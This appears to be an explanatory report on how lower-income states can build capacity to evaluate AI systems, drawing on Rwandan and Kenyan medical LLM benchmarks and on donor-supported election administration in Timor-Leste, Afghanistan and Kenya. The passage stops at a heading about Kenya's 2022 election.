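# Building AI safety and evaluation capacity in lower-income states

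## What AI evaluation capacity is and how outside help can build or replace it

AI evaluation is the systematic testing of what an AI system can do, how it fails and whether its safeguards work. The companies that build AI models test them before release, and since 2023 several governments have set up bodies to run their own tests. A state has evaluation capacity when its institutions can run or commission such tests, understand the results and act on them. Few states have this capacity, and lower-income states (those the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income) have the least. Yet their clinics, schools and ministries already use AI systems that foreign companies built.

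Governments, foundations, companies and United Nations bodies now offer to help build this capacity. Donors have offered similar help to election commissions, public health laboratories and cybersecurity agencies for decades. Some of those institutions kept working after the donors left and others did not, and the reasons are relevant to what AI programmes are likely to leave behind.

### One evaluation from start to finish

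In a small example from Rwanda, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models could safely answer questions from community health workers, who have limited formal training and treat common illnesses in villages. Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan technology company, ran the work with PATH, an international health non-profit.

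The team needed realistic questions, but the usual medical benchmarks draw on examinations written for doctors in rich countries. So 101 community health workers in four districts attended a one-day workshop and spent three weeks recording cases in Kinyarwanda, describing how a patient presented, what the worker did, and what the worker would want to ask a clinician. They sent in 7,143 recordings. Six nurses listened to them, rejected 1,534 as inaudible or too incomplete to answer, and sorted the rest by topic. Linguists corrected the machine transcripts and checked the English translations.

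Five models then answered the questions, as did 14 general practitioners and six senior nurses for comparison. The team reached four of the models through an API, a paid connection that sends text to a model running on someone else's computers. Digital Umuganda ran the fifth, Meditron-70B, itself on two rented AI chips. It could do so because Meditron is an open-weight model, meaning its developers published the trained parameters and anyone with enough computing power can run and test it.

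Judging the answers took the most expensive labour. Six senior doctors marked the answers to a random sample of 524 questions on 11 criteria, each scored from one to five, including agreement with medical guidelines, omission of important information, likelihood of harm and fit with Rwandan conditions. Two doctors marked each answer separately and met to settle any gap of more than one point. The team dropped 18 questions on which they could not agree. The best model, Gemini-2, averaged 4.49, and every model outscored the local clinicians. Four of the models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, and Meditron's output became unusable.

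That result needs some care because the doctors seemed to favour the models' long, structured answers over the clinicians' brief ones, and a single written question captures only part of a consultation. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, got a similar result in Kenya with a stricter design, in which six family physicians did not know whether a person or a model had written each answer. But the Kenyan clinicians wrote by hand in a workshop, just over half of them had less than a year's experience, and the whole exercise was in English. Both studies measure the quality of written advice, not whether patients do better. As a next step, Menon and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, plan to follow Rwandan health workers prospectively.

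### What a test requires

Evaluators first need access to the model, and that access can be fragile. If they use an API, the company can alter or retire the model or close their account. If they download an open-weight model, nobody can take it back.

People cost far more than computing power in this kind of test. In Kenya, generating one model's answers to all the sampled questions cost between US$3.86 and US$8.68. Rutunda and colleagues paid their senior doctors US$9.17 for each question-answer pair they judged, while generating an answer with a model cost less than half a cent. A test also needs people who can design it and analyse the results.

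Evaluation also requires good test sets, and many low-resource languages (those with little machine-readable text) have none. Translated English sets are a poor substitute. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), native Swahili speakers checked machine-translated prompts and found systematic faults, including stilted English phrasing and invented words for ethnic and religious groups. Speakers can write the questions instead, as they did for *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), which tested health chatbots in Hindi, Malayalam and Kannada. Twelve of the 23 native speakers who judged the answers had also helped write the questions.

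There is a strong financial case for having AI do the judging too. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, and Rutunda and colleagues calculated that checking one question per worker per working day would cost over US$13 million a year, even at a tenth of the doctors' fee. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore gave Rwandan questions and answers to five AI judges. Claude 4.1 Opus came closest to the human doctors, matching them on four of the 11 criteria at about 12 cents per evaluation. Virtually all the AI judges gave every answer full marks on demographic bias, while Rwandan doctors saw bias in some.

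*BanTMedQA* (2026) provides similar evidence from Bangla, Bangladesh's main language. An AI judge scored one model's answers to medical questions at 80 per cent, while human assessors gave them 58 per cent. The AI judge's ranking of answers still agreed moderately with the physicians', so such a judge may help to pick the better of two models, but it is a bad guide to whether either is good enough for a clinic. AI judges do better on narrow questions. In the Swahili study, one agreed with a human annotator 95 per cent of the time on whether an English and a Swahili text meant the same thing. The supply of local experts still limits evaluation of clinical quality and local fit.

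The last requirement is an authority that receives the result and acts on it. In Rwanda that would be the health ministry, which could approve an AI assistant for health workers, restrict it to certain topics or reject it.

### Three jobs that go by the same name

Officials and donors talk about "AI testing" as one activity, but it covers three jobs with different requirements.

One kind of AI evaluation tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for dangerous abilities such as helping a user build a weapon or break into computer networks. AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced systems, do this work, ideally before release. Their access depends heavily on the companies' consent. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the director of the United States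 institute spoke of commitments from all the leading developers to work with it on tests. A government with less leverage cannot count on the same treatment. Kenya was the only lower-income state among the ten founding members of the International Network, through which these institutes cooperate.

The Rwandan team's job was to test a system in the language and setting where people will use it. Such testing needs modest computing power and a great deal of local knowledge. As an example of what can go wrong without it, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes how machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". This testing also matters for the safety of frontier models, because models produce unsafe output more readily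 in low-resource languages than in English. A safeguard that works in an English-language laboratory may fail for a Tigrinya speaker, and the laboratory may have nobody who would notice.

The remaining job is overseeing deployers, the hospitals, banks and ministries that use AI systems. An overseer asks what tests a deployer ran, collects reports of failures and can order a system withdrawn. This requires legal powers and inspectors more than computing hardware. The work is ongoing because suppliers update their models, and a good test result for one version does not carry over to the next.

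### Where most states start

In 2025, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent and all other countries together had 10 per cent, according to the report the UN's scientific panel on AI released on 1 July 2026. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, those in China 35 and those everywhere else 13. The panel consists of 40 scientists from every region, and the General Assembly's 2025 resolution asked them to assess AI independently of governments.

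These numbers measure the capacity to build advanced AI better than the capacity to test it, since the Kenyan tests cost only a few dollars per model. The United Nations panel provides more relevant evidence on testing. It judges that most member states depend on systems "they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". It also finds that many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so income alone does not determine which countries can do so.

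The panel also reported that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major AI governance discussions. (The Global South is a loose political grouping of developing countries that includes richer states such as China and Brazil.) The panel took this figure from the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which took it from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The advisory body looked at seven non-UN initiatives from 2019 to 2024, such as the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the declaration from the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park. It counted the countries that were party to none of them, which included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African Group. The count left out UN instruments and predates the dialogue on AI governance that the UN opened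 to all governments in July 2026. It is good evidence that most African governments were absent while others wrote the early rules, but it does not measure evaluation capacity, since a state could endorse all seven texts without employing an evaluator.

### Help that builds and help that replaces

Technical assistance is advice, training, staff, equipment or software that an outside body supplies to help a state perform a function. The Rwandan project included a small amount of it, namely smartphones, a day's training for the health workers and two days' training for the nurses.

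Capacity substitution is assistance in which outsiders perform a function themselves instead of enabling the state to perform it. If the Rwandan health ministry needed an evaluation of a newer model, and a team in London designed the test, ran it and emailed the conclusion, the ministry would have its answer but would be no better able to get the next one itself. Substitution is sometimes the right choice. In an epidemic, a quick result from a foreign laboratory is more useful than a training course. Substitution becomes a problem only when the emergency arrangement becomes permanent.

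Capacity is durable if the state can still perform the function to an acceptable standard after assistance shrinks, staff or governments change, or an emergency strikes. Rutunda and colleagues donated all their questions and answers to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, the health ministry's delivery arm. The capacity would be durable if, in a few years, the centre's staff could use that material, pay Rwandan doctors from the health budget to judge whichever model was then on sale, and get the ministry to act on the result. The donation makes this possible but doesn't show that it will happen. PATH and Digital Umuganda also produced the 2026 follow-up on AI judges. Much of the skill therefore sits in Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company, which is better for Rwanda than having it all in London but not the same as having it in the state.

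A state is dependent when it cannot perform, inspect or replace the function if a particular donor or supplier withdraws. A ministry would be dependent if its health assistant ran on one company's model, no other model worked well enough in Kinyarwanda, and the company's terms barred outsiders from examining it. Engineers and procurement officers use the term lock-in for dependency on a supplier, where the state cannot change or examine a system without the company that sold it.

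Buying in help by choice is different, and the Rwandan project offers an example. The team first translated its questions with Digital Umuganda's own tool, but its linguists had to correct about four in five of the translations. Partway through, it switched to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the linguists left about 96 per cent of the new translations unchanged. The team kept the Rwandan tool and employed people who could tell a good translation from a bad one, so it could have gone back. Regulators make a similar choice when they formally use another regulator's assessment in reaching their own decisions, a practice known as reliance.

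### Form without function

Assistance can also leave behind an institution that looks right but does not do its job. In *Looking Like a State* (2013), the development scholars Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews called this isomorphic mimicry, after the harmless snakes that survive because they have the colours of venomous ones. A government adopts the outward forms of a working institution elsewhere, such as its law, organisation chart and strategy document, and these forms protect it from demands that the institution perform. Donors have reasons to go along, because they can photograph a launch and report it within a budget year, while a working inspectorate may take decades.

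The three authors described a second mechanism, premature load bearing, in which outsiders place unrealistic expectations on a young organisation until it fails and loses local support. A new AI institute with eight staff could fail this way if it were told to assess frontier models for biological risks in its first year.

AI evaluation is unusually easy to imitate without doing any testing. An institute can have a founding decree, a director, a website and a seat at international meetings but lack everything a test requires: an account with a model supplier, a budget for judges, questions in the national language and power over deployers. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because evaluators often keep results confidential and the harm from an untested chatbot is rarely visible. Such an institute could even publish reports that restate what companies chose to disclose. The UN panel observed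 that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers decide to share, which is true in rich countries too.

The usual measures of AI capacity do little to show whether an institute can evaluate AI systems. According to the panel, standard frameworks count investments, training programmes and institutions. Many maturity scores, which rate a country's institutions against a fixed checklist, do the same, so an institute that tests nothing can score most of the points. A two-year-old institute with no results may simply be new, since every institution has a formal structure before it has results. An assessor can distinguish a new institute from one that exists only on paper by looking for a test that its own staff ran, with a recorded date and method, and a decision that somebody made differently because of it.

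### A test of durability, and why it is hard to apply

The definition of durable capacity can be used to test an election commission or a laboratory as well as an AI institute. Applying it means establishing what function the assistance built, who performed it day to day, who paid, and what happened when the help shrank. It also means asking what else could explain the result, which is the weakest part of most claims of success.

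Donors tend to choose countries whose governments are already interested and organised. Rwanda had a national community health programme whose head recommended the participants, a state body ready to receive the data, and a local company that was building Kinyarwanda speech software before the study began. If Rwanda is testing health chatbots competently in 2030, some of the credit will belong to the conditions that drew PATH there. In the United Nations (2026) press release for the panel's report, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said of AI more generally that "the benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist." The choice of country can also make help look less effective than it was, because donors who go to the most fragile states will see more of the institutions they support collapse, however good the help.

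Programmes are rarely evaluated after they end. Donors usually commission the final evaluation while the programme is still funded, when evaluators can count workshops held and officials trained. Few donors pay anyone to return five years later and check whether those officials are still in post. Programmes that appear to survive are also hard to assess, because a second donor often takes over the funding when the first leaves. In those cases, nobody has learned whether the state could manage without assistance.

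A programme's durability is unknown if its funding has never lapsed. Nearly all assistance with AI evaluation is in this position, as it is only a few years old. Better evidence comes from fields where donors began work a generation ago and have since left.

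## Foreign support for elections in Timor-Leste and Afghanistan

Elections are a good case for studying durable capacity, because each vote has a date and a public result, and the losers have a strong incentive to point out mistakes. Running an election means registering voters, hiring and training polling staff, delivering ballots, counting them and settling disputes.

The United Nations at first ran most of the election operations in two lower-income states, Timor-Leste from 1999 and Afghanistan from 2004. By 2018 Timorese officials were organising national elections with modest outside help. Afghanistan's election commissions still relied on foreign advisers and money, and three presidential elections in a row had disputed results.

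### From a UN referendum to a Timorese secretariat

Indonesia invaded Timor-Leste, the eastern half of an island in Southeast Asia, in 1975. In August 1999 the UN organised a referendum there, and 78.5 per cent of voters chose independence. Indonesian troops and allied militias wrecked much of the territory as they left, and the UN governed it until independence in May 2002. For the 2001 election of a constituent assembly, the UN administration created an electoral commission with foreign and Timorese staff and trained the Timorese staff in an intensive course. A year later they led the work in every district for the first presidential election.

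Maley (2023), in *Timor-Leste*, follows the careers of this "Class of 2001". In 2003 the new government set up the Technical Secretariat of Electoral Administration (STAE, from its Portuguese name) within the ministry of state administration. The class supplied its core staff and has supplied all its leaders since. Michael Maley was a commissioner in the 2001 body and later sat on the UN panel that certified the 2007 elections, so he is partly judging his own work, but the secretariat's leadership is a matter of record.

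At first the trained cohort did not form a durable institution. When fighting broke out in 2006 within and between the police and the army, STAE still had a small staff, all at headquarters, and had had few chances to build on the 2001 training. The new prime minister asked the UN to help with the 2007 elections and to verify them. The UN sent a large technical team, with volunteers in every district. It also distributed the ballots and other sensitive materials (Robertson 2019, *Terminal Evaluation Report, Leveraging Electoral Assistance for Regionalized Nation-Building (LEARN)*). Five years after independence, foreigners were again doing a good part of the work of running elections.

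The certification panel told donors afterwards to stop concentrating support on single events and to fund smaller, steadier help for the permanent institutions. The UN Development Programme (UNDP), which managed much of the later support, commissioned the *Evaluation of United Nations Electoral Support Team (UNEST) Project*, based on fieldwork in October 2012. It found that the state was paying to organise its elections, that STAE had gained money and autonomy, and that Timorese officials had led the 2012 votes. Many international advisers were still there that year (Robertson gives both 170 and 130), and UNDP's evaluator thought the country had more than it needed.

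The UN mission closed at the end of that year and most of the advisers left with it. A UN team had concluded that Timor-Leste still needed electoral help, but no donor paid for a UN project until 2016. Other foreign organisations have supported the electoral bodies over the years, so some foreign support may have continued. The next UNDP project, LEARN, began two months before village elections in October 2016. STAE then ran presidential and parliamentary elections in 2017, the first national votes since the UN mission left, and another parliamentary election ten months later. Turnout in 2018 was 81 per cent, and only 1.2 per cent of ballots were invalid. According to Robertson, observers judged each election better run than the one before.

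### Ink, paper and a count that anyone can watch

At a Timorese polling station, voters show a photographic registration card and mark a paper ballot behind a screen. Staff mark each voter with indelible ink to prevent a second vote. As soon as voting ends, they count the ballots on the spot, displaying each one so that everyone present can see the vote, and post the result at the polling centre. Parties and observers can add up the posted results and compare the total with the national figure. The National Commission for Elections (CNE), an independent body that supervises STAE, does the official tabulation, and the Court of Appeal validates it.

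Timor-Leste has marked voters with ink since the 1999 referendum and has declined biometric systems, which identify voters by fingerprints or other physical features. Maley thinks such systems made elections in Kenya and Afghanistan harder to follow. A suspicious party agent can check a hand count without technical knowledge. Running elections manually also requires many polling officials, most of them young, and Maley argues that they later defend the process to their families and friends.

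Repeating the same procedure also gives officials experience that helps when something unexpected happens. In 2022 a government decree on Covid-19 required voters with symptoms to go to the nearest isolation centre and vote there. The country had very few centres and no way to take people to them. STAE left the rule out of its training and did not publicise it, and nobody objected. Maley concedes that this might not have worked in a more litigious society. Timorese officials also rejected most of the Covid measures that a team of foreign experts had proposed for the same election, which suggests that they, not their advisers, were deciding how to run it.

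Timor-Leste's polling stations use simple methods, but the voters' register is a computer database, and UNDP's advisers helped CNE develop the software that tabulates results. Maley doubts that a system that relies on veteran staff and has few written plans would cope as well if the country adopted more complex technology.

### What outsiders still do in Timor-Leste

The handover was less complete than the usual account suggests. LEARN had a planned budget of about $5.7 million, and its funders included Japan and South Korea. Robertson describes the elections of 2016 to 2018 as the first since independence without significant international support, but he also reports two cases of emergency help. On the day of the 2016 village elections, some communities found they had the wrong ballots, and UNDP printed and delivered the right ones that morning. In 2018, after the government had failed to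 pass a budget, LEARN brought in five consultants to help STAE with tasks that included delivering ballots.

A successor project ran from March 2021 to July 2023, through the presidential election of 2022 and the parliamentary election of 2023. *Final Evaluation Report, COVID-Resilient Elections in Timor-Leste (CORE-TL) Project* (London, 2023) gives the project's budget as $4.784 million, of which Japan contributed $4 million, the Timorese government $754,000 and UNDP $30,000. Japan and UNDP therefore supplied 84 per cent, but this share is for a single project that spent much of its budget on constructing and refurbishing offices. The Timorese state was meeting the core costs of its elections by 2007, but relied on donors for much of the training, civic education and work between elections.

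The government paid UNDP $754,000 to buy 22,608 bottles of indelible ink. It could have bought the ink itself, but the political parties trusted ink that came through the UN. This is a good example of a state paying for outside help without becoming dependent on it.

The electoral bodies have less choice about relying on outside help for computing and law. They told London that they would struggle to continue many activities, such as their computer operations, without UNDP. UNDP's evaluator had found in 2012 that both bodies had little or no legal or IT expertise. The election laws are in Portuguese, few Timorese lawyers were available, and the UN's legal advisers complained that they had hardly anyone to train. Robertson found in 2019 that CNE still lacked legal staff, although successive advisers had filled the gap for years.

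STAE has also kept its staff less consistently than the story of the Class of 2001 implies. After a new government took office in 2018, the ministry transferred trained and experienced people out of STAE, and Robertson's interviewees, including former STAE staff, doubted that it could sustain its gains. This is compatible with Maley's account, because a small cohort can keep supplying directors even as STAE loses experienced staff below them. STAE ran national elections in 2022 and 2023, so the gloomier forecasts look exaggerated, although UNDP was helping again by then.

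Evidence on public trust is also mixed. In a US-funded survey in 2018, 81 per cent of respondents had a very favourable view of STAE and another 14 per cent a somewhat favourable one. Yet UNDP staff and civil society groups told Robertson that citizens did not see the electoral bodies as separate from the state and the parties in power. The survey is better evidence of general opinion, but people can approve of a body without believing it is independent.

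The ability to run a vote meets the definition of durable capacity because it outlasted the UN mission and survived changes of government and a pandemic, but the legal and computing support behind it does not meet it.

### Floods and droughts in Afghanistan

The fullest account of election support in Afghanistan is *Elections* (2021), by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the agency that audited American spending there. It draws on programme records and interviews with more than 100 people, though SIGAR warned that some of them had grudges or interests to protect. Donors had spent at least $1.2 billion on seven elections since 2001, including at least $620 million from the United States.

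Afghans held six of the 11 seats on the commission that oversaw the 2004 presidential election, but UN staff carried out many of its functions and 575 international experts supported it. This capacity substitution was defensible because the country had to register its voters from scratch. Problems began when most of the foreign staff left after the 2005 parliamentary election. The UN and the new Independent Election Commission had written a plan for building the commission's skills, but nobody carried it out, probably because the money was gone.

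SIGAR described American funding for Afghan elections as "floods and droughts" because it rose before each vote and fell afterwards. The UN's electoral programme had four staff in the two years after the 2014 election, around 70 for the 2018 election and nearly 180 for the 2019 election. The drop after 2014 was particularly badly timed, because a power-sharing deal had just committed the government to electoral reform. The UN programme closed a month after the reform commission was set up.

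Each surge of support arrived too late for much training, and in 2009, 2010 and 2014 advisers set training aside to get the election held at all. Margie Cook, the chief electoral officer of the UN programme in 2009, called the programme's task "herculean and impossible". A Western donor official told SIGAR that when the commission failed to draw up a budget or buy supplies, the UN would do it instead.

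The advisers' work was often lost between elections. In 2015 they helped the Electoral Complaints Commission, which rules on disputes, write a strategic plan running to 2019. Five years later neither the commission nor its UN adviser knew the plan existed, and SIGAR sent them a copy. Donors also paid for a complaints database in 2014. The commission abandoned it when support ended, and tracked more than 20,000 complaints on spreadsheets in 2018. Donors paid to restore the database in 2019, but provincial staff returned to spreadsheets because they lacked the skills to use it, and some lacked the email addresses it required.

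Afghanistan's two electoral commissions also lost staff. After most elections the government fired the leaders of both for fraud or malpractice, and the commissions then got little done for a year or more. A court sentenced ten of the 12 commissioners who had overseen the 2018 election to five years in prison. In 2018 more than a quarter of the election commission's 457 permanent posts were vacant. The leaders who ran the 2019 election were the first to keep their jobs afterwards.

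Afghanistan's 2018 parliamentary election also shows how technology introduced late can further weaken a weak institution. Less than a month before the vote, the government overruled the election commission and announced that polling staff would verify voters with biometric devices. UN advisers warned the commission in a note to expect legal, technical and operational problems. Staff received little or no training, devices broke or ran out of power, and roughly one in five votes was cast without them. Afterwards it was hard to tell whether a missing biometric record meant fraud or a device failure. The devices did reduce ballot-stuffing, but SIGAR concluded that their main effect was to give candidates another thing to dispute.

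Abdullah Abdullah, the runner-up, disputed the results of Afghanistan's 2009, 2014 and 2019 presidential elections. In 2014 the US secretary of state negotiated a power-sharing deal, and in 2020 Abdullah and Ashraf Ghani held rival inaugurations. SIGAR judged overall that Afghans seemed no closer to running a credible election than they had been in 2004.

There were some gains. The 2014 election led to the first peaceful transfer of power in modern Afghan history, a voter registry in 2018 tied people to particular polling stations for the first time, and in 2019 the Afghan government paid most of the cost of an election for the first time. Whether these gains would have lasted is unknown, because the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 and dissolved both election commissions that December.

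### Why the results differed

Funding gaps seem to do the most damage where no experienced local staff remain to continue the work. Donors tend to blame the Afghan failure on the timing of their money, and SIGAR gave timing more attention than any other feature of the aid, but the comparison with Timor-Leste suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Timor-Leste also had lean periods, from 2002 to 2006 and from 2012 to 2016, and LEARN started just before a vote. During the second lean period, however, the Timorese secretariat kept a permanent staff, including in the districts. In Afghanistan, skilled staff left along with the money, either because they were foreign or because the government had dismissed them.

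Simple tools cannot fully explain the difference between the two countries either. Afghanistan also used paper ballots and inked fingers, and its 2009 and 2014 elections ended in bitter disputes before any biometric device had reached a polling station. Simple procedures reduce the skill an election requires and make cheating easier to see, but they don't remove the motive to cheat.

Political demand probably matters more. In 2006 Timor-Leste's prime minister himself asked for outside verification. Maley believes that the violence of 2006 to 2008 left voters determined not to let rival leaders use them again, and that politicians came to see credible elections as an asset for a small, poor country. In Afghanistan, President Hamid Karzai tried to remove the international members from the complaints body before the 2010 election, and donors made their funding conditional on keeping two of them.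 SIGAR acknowledged that more transparent elections threatened the goals of some Afghan politicians, and that most of the problems it had found were for Afghans to solve. One international official said that no amount of technical capacity inside the commission would fix the root causes of fraud.

The effects of staff continuity are hard to separate from those of government demand for credible elections, because a government that wants such elections has reason to keep the people who know how to run them. Some of the Afghan election staff who lost their jobs had committed fraud, so keeping them would have preserved the wrong skills. Staff continuity in Timor-Leste may therefore have been partly a result of political agreement rather than an independent cause of success.

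Several other differences could explain the outcome without any reference to the quality of the aid.

War is the most obvious explanation for the problems with Afghanistan's elections. The Taliban deliberately attacked them, and election-related violence in 2018 killed 56 civilians and injured 379. Fighting closed polling centres, kept observers away from rural areas and forced the commission to hire whoever was willing to work there. War does less to explain the vacant posts in Kabul, the lost strategic plan or the late decision on biometrics.

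Timor-Leste also has the advantage of being small. It had about 784,000 registered voters in 2018, whereas Afghanistan tried to field around 200,000 polling staff for a single election in 2019. One class of trainees can lead a secretariat in a country of 1.3 million people, but could barely staff the provincial offices of a much larger one.

Oil and gas income, through a petroleum fund created in 2005, pays for most of Timor-Leste's state budget, whereas Afghanistan relied on foreign grants for most of its public spending. Oil income probably helped the Timorese state afford permanent electoral offices across the country. Even so, the electoral bodies ran short of money when coalition governments failed to pass proper budgets in 2018 and 2019.

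The voting system may be the strongest rival explanation. In Timor-Leste's parliamentary elections, voters choose a party's national list and cannot pick candidates by name, so individual candidates gain nothing by buying votes. Parties win seats in proportion to their votes, and every government since 2007 has been a coalition or alliance, so a party that loses one election can hope to join the next government. In Afghanistan, most parliamentary candidates ran as individuals, and only one person could win the presidency. Timor-Leste also elects its president by majority, but that president has much less power than Afghanistan's had.

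Timor-Leste and Afghanistan differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show how much each factor contributed. Comparisons within a country are more reliable because its size and voting system stay much the same. In Afghanistan, the complaints commission had a working tool in 2014 and lost it after support ended. In Timor-Leste, the same cohort that needed extensive foreign help in 2007 led the work in 2012, after the state had hired more staff and given STAE more autonomy. Calmer politics also helped in 2012, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one factor.

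### The electoral cycle approach

The usual remedy for surges and gaps in donor support is the electoral cycle approach, which the UN adopted as policy in 2007. It treats an election as one stage in a continuous process. After the results, officials audit what went wrong, update the voters' list, train staff and propose changes to the law. They then plan, budget and recruit for the next vote before the campaign, the polling and the count. Donors who follow the approach spread their advisers and money over all these stages. A 2006 European Commission paper similarly distinguished "election assistance", meaning help with a polling day, from "electoral assistance", meaning the long-term building of institutions.

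UNDP's support to Timor-Leste from 2008 to 2012 came fairly close to this model. Advisers helped officials revise the election laws, put the voters' list on public display for correction and use the 2009 village elections as a rehearsal for the national ones. They also mentored Timorese counterparts day to day. UNDP's evaluator found that mentoring worked less well in the districts, where the electoral offices had no internet and too few vehicles. Some advisers there therefore spent their time driving colleagues around or going back to UN offices to collect email, which left less time for teaching.

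BRIDGE, short for Building Resources in Democracy, Governance and Elections, is the main training course for election officials that came out of this work. The UN trained Timorese staff with an early version in 2001, and no country has used BRIDGE for longer. Its modules cover subjects such as electoral administration, civic education and gender, and it relies on group exercises more than lectures. Timor-Leste now has enough accredited instructors to run courses with little or no foreign support, and STAE has sent two missions to help with elections in Guinea-Bissau. The capacity to train election officials has therefore lasted, but its effect on the elections is harder to show. Some Timorese officials told the 2012 evaluator that the workshops helped them compare systems abroad but were too generic to use in their daily work.

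SIGAR cited two decades of evaluations from dozens of countries, which found that concentrating support just before a vote limits what it achieves. One British review concluded that a string of short interventions "achieves few sustainable results". This is good evidence against event-driven support, but it does not show that supporting the whole electoral cycle solves the problem.

There is much less evidence that support throughout the electoral cycle solves this problem. UNDP's 2012 evaluation praised the continuity of funding and said that the next cycle, with less assistance, would test the long-term impact. Timor-Leste managed that cycle reasonably well. But both later projects worked mostly on imminent votes, although they were described in terms of the electoral cycle. LEARN supported four elections in its first two years, and London thought it optimistic to expect a cycle approach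 from the short project that followed. LEARN had also planned to ask trained officials whether their knowledge had improved, but never did. Robertson still judged the goal of stronger institutions "substantially achieved", relying on interviews and observers' reports. UNDP commissioned all three evaluations of its own projects, which is another reason for caution.

Afghanistan shows how hard the approach is to keep up. The UN programme that began there in 2012 spent its first 17 months building the commission's skills, but then donors widened its remit and the 2014 election became the priority. Donors everywhere are drawn towards elections and away from training, because a failed election gets more news coverage than a neglected training department. The United States, once among the largest funders, ended its election assistance in 2025, so there is now less money for the years between votes.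 SIGAR had urged donors to support Afghanistan steadily throughout its 2020–2025 electoral cycle, while both commissions still had experienced leaders, but the Taliban took power before anyone could try it.

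## Kenya's election technology and its suppliers

Timor-Leste declined biometric voting systems, but Kenya has used them in three general elections and was trying to buy a new one in December 2026. Kenya is a lower-middle-income country that now also takes part in joint international tests of AI models. The Kenyan state buys the voting equipment itself, so no donor can end the system by withdrawing. But foreign companies have supplied every version, and in 2017 the Supreme Court did not get the full server access it had ordered.

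### What the system does

Kenya turned to election technology after the presidential election of December 2007, when a disputed result set off clashes that killed more than 1,000 people. The discredited electoral commission was disbanded, and the Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission (IEBC) later took over its work. In 2010, a new constitution made transparency a principle of elections, and a later law called for an integrated electronic system.

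Kenya's election system registers voters, identifies them on polling day and transmits results. At registration, staff record each voter's fingerprints and photograph. Software can then compare the records to find people who registered twice, but officials still have to remove the duplicates. Before the 2011 election in the Democratic Republic of Congo, an audit found 700,000 double registrations, and officials ruled that it was too late to remove them.

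On polling day, a device checks the voter's fingerprint against the register. The voter then marks a paper ballot, and officials count the ballots by hand at the polling station. An official types the totals into the device and scans the signed results form, and the device sends both to a central database. The typed totals, the scanned image and the paper form should all match, so comparing them should reveal a change to any one of them.

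### 2013: a return to paper

For Kenya's first system, the French company Safran Morpho made the registration kits and the South African firm Face Technologies supplied the identification devices. The Canadian government offered to help Kenya secure the loans it needed if Kenya bought from an approved company under Canadian supervision. *Digital Dilemmas*, by Cheeseman, Lynch and Willis, cites an estimate of US$120 million for the computers, phones and related equipment, or about US$10 per voter.

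Registration went fairly well, but identification kits failed at some point in more than half of the polling stations, and staff used printed registers instead, which differed slightly from one another. The transmission software multiplied the number of rejected ballots by eight, for reasons nobody has explained. Then a server failed under the volume of data, and results stopped coming in. The commission had left little time for testing and had no backup.

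Officials completed the count on paper after the electronics failed. When the runner-up, Raila Odinga, challenged the result, the Supreme Court checked the paper forms, ordered a re-tally in 22 polling stations and upheld the outcome. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which did not need access to the software to examine the spending, asked the attorney general to recover KSh 305 million, a "brokerage fee" that Kenya had paid to the Canadian Commercial Corporation.

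### 2017: an annulled election and closed servers

Four years later the commission bought an entirely new system, the Kenya Integrated Elections Management System (KIEMS), which uses a single device to identify voters and send results. It chose Safran Morpho as the supplier without a competitive tender, citing a lack of time. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, put the deal at KSh 3.8 billion, while Cheeseman and colleagues give a somewhat higher estimate of more than €40 million.

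Passanti and Pommerolle (2022), in *The (un)making of electoral transparency through technology*, drew on interviews and observation in Nairobi between June 2016 and December 2017. They concluded that the commission was "completely in the hands of the vendor". The company's staff came for a few weeks and left, with no arrangements to transfer knowledge or technology to the commission. The commission and the company did hold public demonstrations and train election agents, but they chose which parts of the system to show. Kenya had paid for capacity substitution, in which outsiders ran an essential part of the election and Kenyan officials learned to use the equipment but not how it worked inside.

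Chris Msando, the acting head of the commission's IT department, was murdered about a week before the vote. His killers are unknown, and the circumstances remain unclear.

On 8 August, domestic monitors found kits in 97 per cent of polling stations, and the kits worked in 92 per cent of those. Results appeared quickly on a website where citizens could look up individual polling stations. But when the commission declared that President Uhuru Kenyatta had won with 54 per cent of the vote, about a quarter of the scanned forms were still missing. It later emerged that users had logged in to the system thousands of times with senior officials' passwords.

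Odinga went back to court and alleged hacking. The Supreme Court ordered the commission to let the parties' experts examine its servers and logs while court-appointed specialists observed, but the commission complied only in part. A majority of the judges counted this against the commission, and on 1 September 2017 the court annulled the election. The judges ruled that procedural failures, many of them digital, were serious enough to make the election unlawful, but they did not find that Kenyatta had received fewer votes than Odinga. Odinga boycotted the new vote in October, turnout fell from nearly 80 to 38 per cent, and Kenyatta won with 98 per cent of the vote.

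Few people outside the commission could judge the claims about hacking. The opposition handed out what it said was a printed log from the commission's servers, but none of the journalists, analysts and observers at the press conference had the skills to tell whether it was genuine. The data later turned out not to support the claim, although this does not show that no hacking took place. In a national survey by the polling firm Ipsos two months after the August vote, just over half of respondents said they mostly or entirely failed to understand what had happened during the count.

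### 2022: a new supplier and a more open count

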